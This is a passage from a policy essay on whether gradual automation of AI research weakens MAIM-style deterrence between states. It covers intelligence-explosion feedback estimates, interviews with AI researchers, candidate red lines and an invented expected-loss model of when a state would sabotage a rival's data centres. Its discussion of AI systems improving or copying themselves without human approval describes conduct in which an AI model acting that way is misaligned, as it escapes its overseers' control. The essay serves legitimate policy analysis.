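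Based on published estimates, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes λ/β equal to 1. They then calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research 15% more productive. To see whether current models reach that threshold, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's engineers have reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, so the feedback seems too weak for now to sustain acceleration.

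The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they note that speeding up human tasks speeds up research as a whole by less. But they also see signs that each point has recently been worth more than the last. An average over 16 points would hide this increase, and the current value is the one that matters. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

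The paper's figures also imply that the acceleration would begin when a laboratory spent between about half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. The range is wide because estimates of how far one better model can replace many copies of a weaker one differ by a factor of two. Even an intelligence service that obtained a rival's accounts would not know what share of spending to look for.

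The ratio λ/β is just as uncertain. The research organisation Forethought has studied the same feedback by asking whether progress would accelerate under full automation. In this model, that acceleration requires a ratio above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Forethought's estimates beside one from Erdil and colleagues, two from Ho and Whitfill that Epoch AI published, and a new one. The last column below converts each ratio into the weight of automated work at which growth would begin to accelerate.

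| Basis of the estimate | λ/β | Weight of automated work needed (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Several domains (Forethought) | 1 to 4 | 25% to 100% |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 83% |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 79% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 53% |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | never |
| AI systems, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 93% |

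These central values are imprecise. For language models, the range is 1.07 to 3.21, which puts the threshold anywhere between 31% and 93%. Most of the other ranges extend below 1, where there is no threshold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to argue that full automation could speed up AI progress tenfold within about a year and a half, if the ratio holds and nothing else gets in the way. The group of 22 includes senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics. They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate.

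Tadepalli also questions whether a single number can describe automated research, and drops the simple model's assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the work it does per unit of computing on tasks it has already taken over. If only the work per unit of computing improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If only the share of tasks improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computers over more tasks, and its AI workforce doesn't grow. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

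In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible because the human share can shrink quickly enough. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. This assumes that METR's tasks have the same distribution of lengths as real research tasks, and that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Neither assumption seems safe, since METR's tasks have clearer criteria for success than much real research.

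Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and progress accelerated in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a 49% probability of an explosion, because the inputs only reflect the spread of published estimates. The amount of work per unit of computing was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Knowing how fast that amount improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together. If this is right, whether a break occurs depends mostly on a technical rate inside the laboratories. The number of people still involved in the research, which would determine whether a ban on fully automated research applies, may matter less.

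An acceleration may also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose the low-level programs that run on AI chips use half the chips' potential. AI might improve them very quickly, but only by a factor of two, after which the parts it can't improve would limit further progress. When METR had agents try to make a small language model train faster, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. A deterrer that mistook such a spurt for the start of an explosion might attack a nuclear power over a speedup that was about to end.

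Even a lasting acceleration might stay narrow. AI could improve rapidly at problems where a computer can check the answer, including much of AI research, but slowly at work that needs data from the outside world. AI research would then have passed a breaking point without an equally sudden change in the military or economic power that a rival state fears.

### What 25 researchers expected

AI researchers disagree about whether to expect a break. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, which milestones would show that a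 rapid acceleration was under way, what risks it carried, and whether any red line should trigger a major response from developers or governments.

Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part. Seven were found through publications on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who had already thought about automated research were therefore probably overrepresented, and those who found the idea silly may not have replied. One author alone devised the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions on several questions. The paper acknowledges that the sample was not random and claims no consensus among researchers. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this result can't be generalised to the field.

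Seventeen participants described roughly the same path, which the study divides into three stages. In the first, AI speeds up researchers' work, and human oversight is the bottleneck. In the second, AI handles parts of a project on its own while people set the direction. In the third, AI runs the full research cycle. One professor expected that by then people would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

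The stages are hard to tell apart. The quotation illustrating the speed-up stage comes from a company researcher who imagined a coding agent that made them about five times faster. The quotation illustrating collaboration comes from the same researcher, describing a coding tool that made them three to five times faster. Measured by speed, the two stages are the same. The move to the full cycle can also be gradual, even though it sounds more like a change of kind. It depends on who chooses the next experiment, and a laboratory can hand over those choices a few at a time.

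Another company researcher criticized the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement is absent today and that somebody will one day get it working. This researcher thought the change was "much more gradual". A colleague at a leading company believed in a "bootstrapping level", a set of abilities that a model needs before it can improve without people, such as evaluating and ranking its own answers. Once models crossed that level, human time would no longer limit progress.

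These two views may be compatible. The gradual view describes how the abilities arrive, and the bootstrapping view describes what happens to research afterwards. The difference is much like that between φ rising slowly and growth starting to accelerate. The example also suggests that a line at such a level would be hard to use. The researcher called the example a toy version of the problem and said that models couldn't do it "until relatively recently". If models can now rank their own answers, they crossed at least the toy threshold without anyone treating it as an event.

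Participants' views of the path ahead varied partly with where they worked. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear route through incremental improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, and one PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. The sceptics' view is more favourable to deterrence. If automation requires a breakthrough, there may be a distinct event to watch for, whereas the companies' route may offer only a series of gradually better models. But outsiders might miss the breakthrough too, since half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

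The group was split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. The most important one for deterrence is what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. An abstract line such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure, and a concrete line that is easy to measure, such as a benchmark score, describes something else. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk".

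This trade-off puts two of MIRI's conditions in conflict. The line has to be concrete enough for a rival to understand, but it also has to follow the danger closely enough that a rival can't get around it. The two models illustrate the conflict. The share of code that AI writes is fairly concrete, but it could approach 100% without any acceleration. The weight of automated work follows the danger much more closely, but no government could put a number on it and expect a rival to agree.

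Participants also raised practical objections. One company researcher expected verifying compliance to be a "nightmare". Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Another company researcher thought that AI might reach almost any threshold set in the near future without much happening, which would make the line look silly. That would embarrass a regulator, but a government that had threatened sabotage would have to either attack over something harmless or show that its threat was empty.

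A former company researcher partly defended red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule leaves less room for argument about what it means, and suspicious rivals might value that more than accuracy. Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. But they were mostly discussing rules that a government could impose on companies within its reach, and a deterrer can't require reports from a rival's laboratory.

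### Why more evidence may not settle it

Better data may not show whether a break is coming. CSET found that participants at its workshop who had strong views fell mostly into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how research works. CSET describes four such pictures.

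In two of these pictures, AI automates a growing share of research and makes it ever more productive. The gains compound into an explosion if λ/β is above 1, but if it is below 1, each round yields too little to drive the next and progress fizzles out. In the picture that CSET names after Amdahl's law, AI never manages to do some tasks, and these limit the pace of research. In the last, which CSET calls the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so the list of tasks grows as AI works through it and full automation keeps receding.

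Each group can explain away the other's evidence. When the workshop met in July 2025, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress would see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that the models would soon catch up. Likewise, those who expect fast progress can point to the growing share of tasks that AI has taken over, and those who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks are easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only brings AI to the next obstacle sooner.

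For this reason, CSET thinks it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could disagree in the same way, and each would have a reason to favor the interpretation that served its interests. The state ahead could call its work ordinary software engineering, while the state behind could interpret the same work as the first months of an intelligence explosion.

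The most useful evidence may also arrive last. CSET arranges the tasks of AI research on a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and it warns that data on progress there may be scarce until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, it suggests timing how quickly AI climbs from each rung to the next. That would give a deterrer some warning if the higher rungs resemble the lower ones, but the two groups disagree about whether they do.

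## How small steps weaken a threat to act

The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of modern deterrence theory, explained salami slicing in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parents forbid it to go into the water. The child sits at the edge with its feet in. When nobody objects, it stands up, wades about, then drifts deeper, and soon the parents are only asking it to stay where they can see it. They never gave permission to swim, but no single change was big enough to make a scene over. Schelling thought that states wear down each other's commitments in the same way, for instance by breaking a truce with small violations that gradually grow.

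MIRI cites Ukraine and Taiwan as present-day examples of advancing in small steps, and expects the same tactic in AI research. IAPS describes a physical version, in which the United States could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so slowly that China never saw a clear reason to intervene.

Unlike the child, who is testing its parents, an AI company usually isn't testing anyone. If it lets a coding agent run for six hours when last year's ran for one, it probably just wants the work done sooner. A rival therefore can't infer much about a government's intentions from such a step, and the government may not know that its companies are approaching anything forbidden.

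### Weighing the whole loss

No government would risk a war because a rival's coding agents had improved by a few per cent. But a government that looks ahead doesn't have to weigh the war against those few per cent. It can ask where the path leads and weigh the war against the whole loss at the end. Four quantities then matter:

- p is the probability that the path ends in the rival's dominance if nobody interferes.
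- D is the loss to the deterrer if that happens.
- q is the chance that sabotage works.
- C is what the attack costs the deterrer, including the risk of retaliation.

An attack reduces the deterrer's expected loss by q × p × D, so acting is better than never acting once

q × p × D > C

Suppose that D is 100, C is 20 and q is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The deterrer acts once p passes 40%. If p starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points with each step, the deterrer acts at step 16, when p is 42%. A deterrer that looked only at the latest step would never act, because an attack would gain it 1 (half of 2% of 100) and lose it 20. Small steps alone therefore prevent a deterrer from acting only if it judges each step separately.

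But the rival has to guess all these numbers. The table shows when it would expect an attack if it guessed one wrong. The deterrer's real trigger is step 16 in every row.

| What the rival believes | Step at which it expects an attack |
|---|---|
| The deterrer's actual numbers | 16 |
| Sabotage has a 40% chance of working | 21 |
| An attack would cost the deterrer 30 | 26 |
| The rival's dominance would cost the deterrer 50 | 36 |

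A rival that believes C is 30 would think it was safe until step 26, but the attack would come ten steps earlier. The mistake in the last row may be the easiest to make, since governments tend to see their own intentions as harmless. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their response to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

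The deterrer can't solve this by announcing how much it expects to lose by attacking and how likely the attack is to succeed. The rival knows that the deterrer has a reason to understate its losses and exaggerate its chance of success.

Misjudgements of this size matter only because p rises slowly. Suppose p stayed at 10% for years and then jumped to 70%. The deterrer would act at the jump whether C was 20 or 30, so a rival that misjudged C would still correctly predict when the deterrer would act. A jump like this would let two governments agree on when the threat applies even if they disagreed about the underlying estimates.

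In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks the "clear red line" that helped nuclear deterrence work. A state can tolerate a rival's missiles and respond only when the rival launches them. They find no such unmistakable step in AI development, and call this a "salami slicing problem". If the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, they ask, how much is too much for China? The red line is the first of seven features that they say made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM also lacks visible attacks, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules, and that the remaining three features are uncertain.

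Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should be compared with American action against Iran's nuclear programme rather than with nuclear retaliation, because MAIM is meant to disrupt a project before it succeeds. Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that for states outside the recognised nuclear powers, the red line is building a weapon, and that this line is also quite clear. That seems to overstate its clarity, since a state can enrich uranium by degrees and leave its purpose in doubt, and governments argued for years about how close Iran was to a bomb. The Iranian case does show that states will use force against a gradual programme without waiting for an unmistakable final act. It is weaker evidence that the threat of force prevents such a programme, because Iran had continued for years under threat.

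### Why a line announced early may be a bluff

A deterrer might try to remove the guesswork by choosing a step and announcing it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND writes that an explicit red line can make a threat more credible but also shows the rival how far it can safely go. If the deterrer announces step 16, the rival can stop at step 15 with p at 40%, and the deterrer has to accept that risk.

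Announcing an earlier step would also make the threat harder to believe. At step 8, p is 26%, so an attack would reduce the deterrer's expected loss by 13 but cause it a loss of 20. Once the rival had taken that step, the deterrer would be better off doing nothing, and a rival that understood this would ignore the line. The deterrer could make the threat believable by staking its reputation on it, provided that backing down would then mean a loss of more than 7. Mueller mentions public commitments of this kind, which are politically damaging to abandon, but he also notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such threats in the past decade.

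Gradual automation makes it even easier to back down. A leader who promised to respond if a rival invaded an ally can hardly deny that an invasion happened. But if the promise was to respond when a rival's laboratory moved from "mostly automated" to "fully automated" research, the leader can say that a few people still approve the experiments, so the laboratory hasn't crossed the line. Because this excuse saves face, the promise never put much of the leader's reputation at stake, and the rival can work this out in advance.

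### Why one more step looks cheap

The rule q × p × D > C only compares attacking with never attacking. Even when it holds, attacking later may be better than attacking now, and a deterrer at step 16 usually has a good reason to wait.

At that point p is 42%. An attack would reduce the expected loss by 21 and itself cause a loss of 20, for a net gain of 1. But the rival's project might stall on its own. Suppose a stall would remove the danger, and success at the next step would raise p to 44%. The current 42% must be the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance of success is 42/44, or about 95%. If the deterrer waits and the project succeeds, an attack at the next step gains 22 minus 20, or 2. The expected gain from waiting is 95% of that, about 1.9, which is nearly twice the gain from attacking now.

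The deterrer can repeat this reasoning at step 17 and find that waiting is still better. An attack now could be an expensive strike on a project that would have failed anyway, and at step 16 the deterrer itself thinks the project will probably never lead to dominance. Waiting also leaves time for better intelligence, a change of government on the other side, or a negotiated settlement. This differs from the parents' trap on the beach because the deterrer can see exactly where the steps lead and still be right to wait at each one.

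Waiting is riskier when delay makes sabotage less likely to work. In the example, if q fell from 50% to below about 48% by the next step, the deterrer would do better to attack at once. A rival might cause this by dispersing its computers or moving them underground. The rival might also be about to enter a short final stretch in which its systems improve too fast for anyone to stop. A deterrer that expects either has a strong incentive to act early, even though the latest visible step was as small as the others.

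Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees this final stretch as a weakness of the whole proposal, since a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. He recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking it. This would lower q and, once complete, should reduce the temptation to attack. While the work was under way, however, a rival would see its chances of a successful attack fall each month, which would favour attacking immediately. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, presumably for this reason.

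The deterrer also has to know which step the rival has reached. Jason Ross Arnold's criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) centres on this requirement. He thinks MAIM relies too much on tracking chips, computing power and data centres, since progress can also come from new algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose January 2025 R1 model surprised senior American officials and had needed far less infrastructure than leading American models.

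Arnold distinguishes false positives from false negatives. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. If the deterrer in the example overestimates p by ten points, it acts at step 11, and if it underestimates p by ten points, it acts at step 21. The rival would have to predict this error as well as the deterrer's real values.

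According to Arnold, a fearful government with ambiguous evidence must choose between waiting for more information and attacking, and each side knows that the other faces the same choice. A state that expects an attack may decide to strike first. However, Arnold is mostly worried about sudden spurts of progress, while the objection about coding tools concerns gradual progress. When progress is slow, a state loses little by watching for another month and may learn a good deal. His argument adds most to the objection if a long period of gradual progress ends in a sudden spurt, because a deterring state could spend years learning that waiting is safe just before it becomes dangerous. He also thinks that MAIM could work if states tracked more indicators and set clear thresholds for action.

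### What everyday use adds

So far, the deterrer's loss from an attack has stayed at 20 while the rival's project advanced. With coding tools, that loss is likely to grow too. As more hospitals, shops and software firms come to depend on the models that also speed up AI research, sabotaging the computers that run them does more damage to people who have nothing to do with that research. Those harmed may include the deterrer's own citizens, or companies in countries whose support it needs.

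If C starts at 20 and rises by half a point with each step, the deterrer waits until step 31, when p has reached 72%, instead of acting at step 16. If C rises by a full point, the deterrer never acts. Each step adds 1 to both the expected loss that an attack would prevent and the cost of attacking, so the benefit never catches up with the cost. In that case, gradual automation defeats a deterrer that looks ahead, because the rival's economy becomes more entangled with the technology as fast as the technology becomes more threatening.

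A state could try to sabotage one laboratory's research without interrupting its commercial services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable uses, partly to protect data centres that only serve consumers. Arnold doubts that the United States or China could do this accurately and in time. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspections may not help much because AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost identical and are closely integrated. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's armed forces, but an inspector trying to tell what an AI model was for might need to see its code and training data, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

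AI research may be even harder to distinguish from other software work than military AI is from civilian AI. A single company can do both on the same afternoon, using the same model and chips.

Ordinary use also gives the activity a legitimacy that an attack on it lacks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training AI models as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating certain training runs as something like an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But the world learned of nuclear weapons when they destroyed two cities, whereas coding agents were introduced as a subscription product and become more familiar with each improvement.

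The deterrer's own companies also use these tools. If Washington threatened Beijing over laboratories where agents write most of the code, the same description would fit Anthropic, an American company. A threat is still possible, since nuclear powers keep arsenals while threatening anyone who uses one against them. But keeping a missile is clearly different from launching it, whereas a laboratory that has a coding agent uses it all day. The deterrer would need to define the uses it objects to in a way that excludes its own.

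A state's own use of AI may also make its threat less necessary. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that the danger comes from the gap between two states' capabilities, so they have less reason to sabotage each other if they are confident the gap will stay small. If both sides take the same steps at about the same rate, p might hardly rise. The defender added that this confidence could disappear if progress accelerated, because a lead of a few months would then become a large gap in capability.

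### What the rival would have to stop doing

A threat includes a promise because, as Schelling noted, warning someone not to take another step works only if they believe they will be safe once they stop. Everyday use of coding agents makes it hard to work out which conduct would be safe.

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, says that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, especially if it aims for superintelligence. As Arnold notes, all the major American AI laboratories already say that AGI or superintelligence is their goal. If China adopted the same wording, these companies' mission statements would already cross its line. The companies could rewrite the statements without changing their research, but that would hardly reassure China. Banning AI research altogether would, but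 few governments would accept a ban. Some set of restrictions between these two might satisfy China, but the United States would have to guess which.

A threatened state may also see little to gain from stopping. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued this in a March 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halted its own AI development would bear "essentially the same costs" as one that suffered a sabotage attack. Either way it would lose the programme, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Small steps strengthen this temptation, because the state can take one more without knowing whether it has reached the point that would trigger an attack.

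Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If the deterrer reserves its most serious threats for the riskiest methods, above all fully automated research, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. Switching methods would be a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning AI. But both sides must be able to distinguish the risky methods from the safer ones, and gradual automation makes that difficult.

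A line is harder to enforce once a rival has crossed it. Schelling called a threat meant to make someone act, or undo something, "compellence", to distinguish it from deterrence. A state that holds back can say it never meant to act, but one that reverses course does so in public, under pressure, and loses what it has invested. The side making the demand also has to set a deadline and decide how much reversal is enough.

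AI laboratories could physically reverse some of their automation quickly, as OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July 2026 showed. But OpenAI acted for its own reasons and soon restored the service. A company that permanently reversed automation at a foreign government's demand would have to return work to people who had stopped doing it, and perhaps hire many more, while its competitors kept their agents.

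Gradual progress mainly weakens threats that set an early line. No laboratory is known to have fully automated its research, so laboratories could still comply with a threat against full automation by holding back. In early 2025, holding back would also have been enough to comply with a threat to punish any laboratory where AI wrote most of the code. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic would have had to undo a change that reached most of its engineering. If governments wait for better evidence before choosing a line, laboratories may already have crossed it in the ordinary course of business.

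### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also fear attacks launched on poor intelligence. In a passage Mazarr quotes from their commentary, they argue that the critical moment would be so hard to identify that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Uncertainty about the critical moment not only lets one rival go too far but might also make the other attack too soon.

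Hendrycks and Khoja accept that premature attacks and poor visibility make conflict more likely, but they say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to dominate it will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. Other researchers, who are less enthusiastic about sabotage, also locate the danger in the race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that states have an incentive for preventive war if they believe AGI brings decisive superiority, particularly if the leading state can't credibly promise not to use it. Frelinger and Mueller likewise trace the risk to the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

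The calculation supports this reply up to a point, because it doesn't assume that any government has endorsed MAIM. A deterrer with those beliefs would reach its trigger at the same step even if it had never heard of MAIM, and the rival would be just as likely to misjudge the trigger, so abandoning MAIM wouldn't remove these dangers.

Adopting MAIM could lead a state to attack earlier, however. Its proponents want states to keep AI projects vulnerable and build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Suppose these measures reduce C from 20 to 10. The deterrer would then attack at step 6 instead of step 16, when p is only 22%. Each attack would do less harm, but by the deterrer's own estimate nearly four out of five would hit projects that would never have led to dominance. The measures also include inspections and regular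 talks, which might reduce misjudgements enough to make up for this, though that is uncertain. An attack that happens because MAIM lowered C should still count against MAIM, even if the fear behind it came from the race.

The danger depends partly on how gradual progress affects that fear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. In the calculation, p might then never reach 40%, and the deterrer would be right never to act. Gradual progress would make MAIM both unworkable and largely unnecessary. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in her contribution to the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might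 be safer.

Mazarr and Kreps could both be right about different paths. If progress stays gradual to the end, Mazarr's reassurance seems sound. But if governments expect a sudden acceleration at some point, a long approach gives them more years to misread each other, as Kreps fears. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He cites reports that Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, but he accepts that a single clear threshold could change this.

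Oscar Delaney, who helped to describe the salami slicing problem, doesn't think it rules out sabotage. His later analysis for IAPS lists the lack of clear red lines among the reasons China might hold back. He still estimates that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, there is about a 60% chance it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives MAIM about a 25% chance of being right as a prediction, because China might not expect that outcome and the United States might not back down. Both estimates are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent.

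## Lines defined by what the AI does and what people still do

A government that wanted to announce its line in advance could describe the work inside a rival's laboratory. Five descriptions recur in the debate:

- AI writes most of the laboratory's code.
- Agents finish research tasks of a stated length alone.
- AI improves AI without explicit human approval.
- AI plans and carries out the development of its successor.
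- A fleet of thousands of agents does fully automated research.

A useful line must be one that the rival has not yet crossed and that ordinary commercial use of the same tools does not cross. Crossing it must bring the rival closer to what the deterrer fears, and the deterrer must be able to detect the crossing from abroad in time to act.

### AI writes most of the code

The leading laboratories have crossed this line and said so publicly. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that several of them report that AI generates most of their new code.

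The crossing would be harder to detect than these announcements suggest, because they are voluntary and a threat would give companies a reason to stop publishing the figure or to count differently. If an engineer accepts ten lines from an assistant and rewrites four, somebody has to decide whether AI wrote ten lines, six or none. The share of code written by AI also does not distinguish an AI laboratory from its customers, since a firm that makes payroll software with a coding agent could easily have a higher share than the company that built the agent.

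The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to danger. An October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers who write only a tenth of their code themselves would be less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

A better version of this line would measure how much a laboratory depends on its agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure. The paper describes agents as automating "most internal research and engineering" once a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors work at Western institutions and at Chinese ones such as Tsinghua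 University and Shanghai AI Lab, which matters because both governments would have to understand the line.

If output is proportional to staff, laying off half the staff halves output. Giving up agents that double everyone's productivity also halves it, so the threshold corresponds to a twofold productivity gain. Anthropic's engineers have estimated their own gain at fourfold. That is probably too high, but even if the real gain is much smaller, the company may already be past the threshold.

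No laboratory is going to lay off half its researchers to test the threshold. A temporary shutdown like OpenAI's in July might give the company a rough idea of how much it depends on agents, but a foreign state would have to learn how much work had stopped. Clymer and colleagues also call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", meant to help developers know when certain safeguards should be ready. They thought that most safety practices needed over two years of preparation, but Anthropic had little more than a year if it crossed the threshold by mid-2026.

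### Agents finish long tasks alone

A state might instead threaten to act if a rival's agents could complete research tasks that take a skilled person a certain amount of time, such as a month. Clymer and colleagues projected in April 2025 that agents might manage a week of software engineering by early 2027, and progress seems to have been slightly faster. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 has kept doubling every four months, it reached a working week of 40 hours around September 2026 and will reach a working month of 160 hours around May 2027. METR's present tasks are too short to confirm either date. In late 2026, agents would probably still be short of a one-month line, though perhaps by only half a year.

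A rival can check this line without spying, at least for models on sale. It can get access to a model, through an intermediary if necessary, then run the tests and compare its results with METR's. This is the only one of the lines with a measurement that two governments suspicious of each other can both repeat.

But the most advanced models are often not publicly available. According to The Indian Express, METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a laboratory's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and time horizons double every four months, a rival that tests the public model will measure half the internal model's horizon.

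The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as finishing a task alone, including how often the model must succeed and how much human help it can have. The same model has a shorter time horizon if it must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. An agent that works for three days and then asks which of two datasets to use has had human help, but too little to reassure the other government. If any help counted, a laboratory could stay behind the line by having its agents ask such a question once a week.

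Length also leaves out how clearly somebody has defined the task. *RSI Is the New AGI* summarises how Claude Code performed at Anthropic on four kinds of task, which a language model had sorted:

| Task | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% |
| Open-ended, with no clear solution or measure of success | under 20% | 76% |

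Success on open-ended tasks rose by more than 56 percentage points in eight months, while success on trivial ones rose by little more than ten. A line based on task length alone would catch an agent that can spend a month converting old software to a new language, but miss one that can decide in an afternoon which experiment should get the next month's computing time, even though the second may be more of a threat.

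Customers want agents that work for longer, so companies have a strong reason to sell them, and a line at one month would soon cover ordinary products. Anthropic has tried to separate AI research from other uses. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had limited how well its newest models helped with requests aimed at frontier AI development, because recent models could accelerate their own development. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the disclosure in a post about a complaint that customers would never know if a model had stopped helping them. The restriction suggests that a company can tell AI research from other coding well enough to treat them differently. But the company does this by looking at requests, which a foreign state can't see.

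### AI improves AI without human approval

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

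The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Unlike the others, this line has a text that experts from both sides have accepted and that at least one of the governments has heard. Its penalties are far milder than MAIM's. The scientists wanted countries to register large training runs, and to shut developers out of world markets if their home governments didn't enforce the limits.

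The wording requires people to assist as well as approve but leaves the amount of assistance undefined, so supplying the computers might count. "Able to" suggests that a laboratory could break the rule by owning a system that could improve itself, even if nobody let it do so. The rule also sets no minimum capability, so it would cover a spam filter that improves itself without anyone's approval by retraining on new messages every night. A deterrer would therefore have to restrict the line to the most advanced systems.

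A similar difficulty came up in an online discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. A defender of the Call said that a ban on self-improvement was meant to stop the precursors of more dangerous systems. A commenter objected that laboratories already use AI throughout their research to write code, help design hardware, run evaluations and provide feedback for training other models. Training could itself count as a kind of self-improvement, the commenter added. If the ban covered only fully autonomous work, a laboratory could have a person rubber-stamp the AI's decisions without slowing an intelligence explosion by much. The commenter suggested instead limiting what agents could achieve on long practical tasks, such as running a small business. That limit would not depend on whether a person had approved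 the AI's decisions, but it would bring back the problems of measuring task length.

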